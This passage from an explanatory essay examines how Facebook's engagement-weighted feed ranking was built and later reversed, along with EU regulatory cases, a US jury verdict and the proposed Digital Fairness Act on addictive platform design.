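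The company also had a commercial reason. Leaked documents reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2021 showed that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017. Staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. A ranking that encouraged conversation could serve both users and the company.

The new score gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" 5 points, and a substantial comment 30 points. Suppose a family photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of an emoji reaction and a 0.2% chance of a substantial comment. Its score is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.21. A divisive political post with chances of 2%, 4% and 1%, respectively, scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.52, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

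In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that an employee had warned at the time that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

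According to the *Journal*, internal researchers reported in 2019 that political parties in Europe had made their posts more negative because of the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80%. The team's account of its own motives is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it describes a response by creators that an ordinary A/B test would miss.

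Facebook reversed the change piece by piece. It cut the reshare weight in 2020 and reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero that September. The *Post* reported that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook didn't fall. In the example above, the political post's score would drop to 0.32 without the angry reactions, but it would still score higher than the family photo because of the comments.

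Facebook had also come to treat the proxy as a goal in itself. Staff had found that they could reduce misinformation about politics and health by no longer boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and they wanted to extend this change to other subjects. According to an employee's notes of a 2020 meeting, quoted in the *Journal*, Zuckerberg would not do so if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

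Facebook argued that its 2018 ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. That is true, and the 2020 experiments with chronological feeds found no significant effect on political attitudes. But those experiments couldn't test whether the 2018 ranking had changed what parties and publishers wrote. Facebook's defence also leaves out the misinformation and abuse that its own staff had measured.

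### The European cases

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their designs create. The European Commission, which enforces the law, therefore does not have to prove that a feature harmed a particular person before acting against a company for ignoring a risk.

The TikTok Lite case was the first to end under these rules. In April 2024, TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain with a programme that gave adults points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission opened a case that month because it suspected TikTok had not properly assessed the risks beforehand, especially to children. TikTok suspended the programme within days, and in August it made a legally binding promise to withdraw it from the EU permanently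 and not to launch a substitute. The Commission closed the case without ruling on whether the rewards were addictive.

Most apps don't pay people to watch, so the later cases concern ordinary design features. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, partly because infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company ByteDance's global turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

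In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that the Commission was concerned about addictive use, particularly by children and vulnerable adults.

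The evidence is much better for autoplay than for infinite scroll. Meta could test each feature by removing it for a random group of users and measuring their sleep and regret as well as their time spent on its apps. Because the DSA makes Meta responsible for assessing the risk, a lack of such tests counts against the company more than it would if the regulator had to prove harm.

On 6 November, the European Commission issued a second preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about the feedback loop in its recommendations. The press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026) describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission warns that such "rabbit holes" can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

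Experiments with automated accounts support the first half of this argument, since TikTok's feed responds quickly to what an account watches. But Pecher and colleagues' accounts got far more videos on some topics than on others, so the Commission needs evidence about the specific topics at issue. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies, which found that children who engaged with videos about mental health could end up with feeds full of depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also heard from young people and bereaved parents, whose testimony shows how severe the harm can be, but not how often the feed causes it.

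All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Dittmer wants binding rules on design instead of a series of quick fixes. The Commission has meanwhile extended its scrutiny to shopping. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission opened proceedings against the retailer Shein over points and similar rewards for using its app.

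### The Los Angeles verdict

An American jury decides whether a company's conduct harmed the person who sued. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), this was the first time a US jury had held major social media companies liable on these grounds. TikTok had settled before the trial.

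The case concerned harm to one young woman's health. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026), and YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

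A $6 million award is small for companies of this size, but a thousand similar awards would come to $6 billion, and many other families, school districts and states have sued. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so these plaintiffs usually blame the design of the product rather than individual posts.

Internal documents matter in such cases because they can show what a company knew. In November 2025, filings in a related federal case quoted an Instagram researcher who called the app "a drug" and a colleague who replied that they were "basically pushers". According to Reuters, the filings described a 2020 Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying the result. Meta replied that the plaintiffs had cherry-picked quotations and that it had stopped the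 study because the method was flawed.

The exchange about drugs shows how two employees talked about their work, but it is poor evidence of how the app affected its users. The study is better evidence, but its participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations may have affected their answers. Either document could still help show that staff knew of a possible risk, which matters for negligence.

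A verdict about one person can't establish how much harm a product does on average. It is compatible with the small average effects on wellbeing that Allcott and colleagues found, because a product can harm a few people badly while having little effect on most.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would apply to consumer businesses of every size, not only the largest platforms. The explanatory text in the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that the existing 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices predates the attention economy. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that services would have to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company designed them to have that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it.

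The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

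The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, or about €30 for each person in the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that this figure covers the whole package and includes the value of lost time. Putting a price on lost time requires deciding which hours people lost and which they enjoyed, so the estimate depends on the same judgement as the model with two selves.

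Critics disagree about whether an off switch does too little or too much. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the Act leaves too much of the work to users. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC had asked for addictive features to be off by default. In September, the European Parliament voted 395 to 136 for proposals that included a ban on the most addictive practices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament pushes for ban on addictive online content* (2026).

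Whether autoplay is on by default could matter more than whether people can turn it off. Turning off autoplay cut Netflix viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day. Assuming the effect was the same for everyone, average viewing would fall by about one minute if 5% of people turned it off, and by about 17 minutes if it were off by default and 20% turned it back on. The option to turn it off could still be useful, because the 5% might include many of the people who most want to cut down. Having it off by default would also inconvenience people who like autoplay.

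The Commission's own scientists at the Joint Research Centre published a review of the evidence, *Addictive online design* (2026), on the same day as the proposal. It covers how such features work, the risks to wellbeing, the effectiveness of different policy measures, and gaps and points of debate. Among the measures that researchers have tested directly, time limits have unusually good support from Allcott and colleagues' experiment. But researchers helped the participants set their limits, and a time-limit setting deep in a menu would probably do less.

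ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, rejects the whole category of addictive design. It argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a law against "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television. Social media addiction is indeed not a recognised disorder, but people can use an app more than they want to without having a disorder. The comparison with books is harder to answer, because a gripping novel also keeps people up at night. The law therefore needs to distinguish clearly between features that encourage compulsive use and features that people simply enjoy.

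Regulation also raises free speech objections, especially in the United States. Companies argue that choosing which posts people see is a form of speech. Rules about ranking affect that choice, while a ban on infinite scroll leaves a platform free to show any post it likes. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court.

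In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court majority treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own standards as expression, but left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. The following year, a federal appeals court let stand most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children, but blocked a provision about displaying like counts.

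A feed driven only by users' behaviour is the simplest form of the learning loop, and it may have the weakest claim to protection as speech. Few real feeds are that simple, because people at the company choose how much each kind of behaviour counts and demote some kinds of content. A court might have to decide whether X expresses an opinion when it counts a reply as ten likes.
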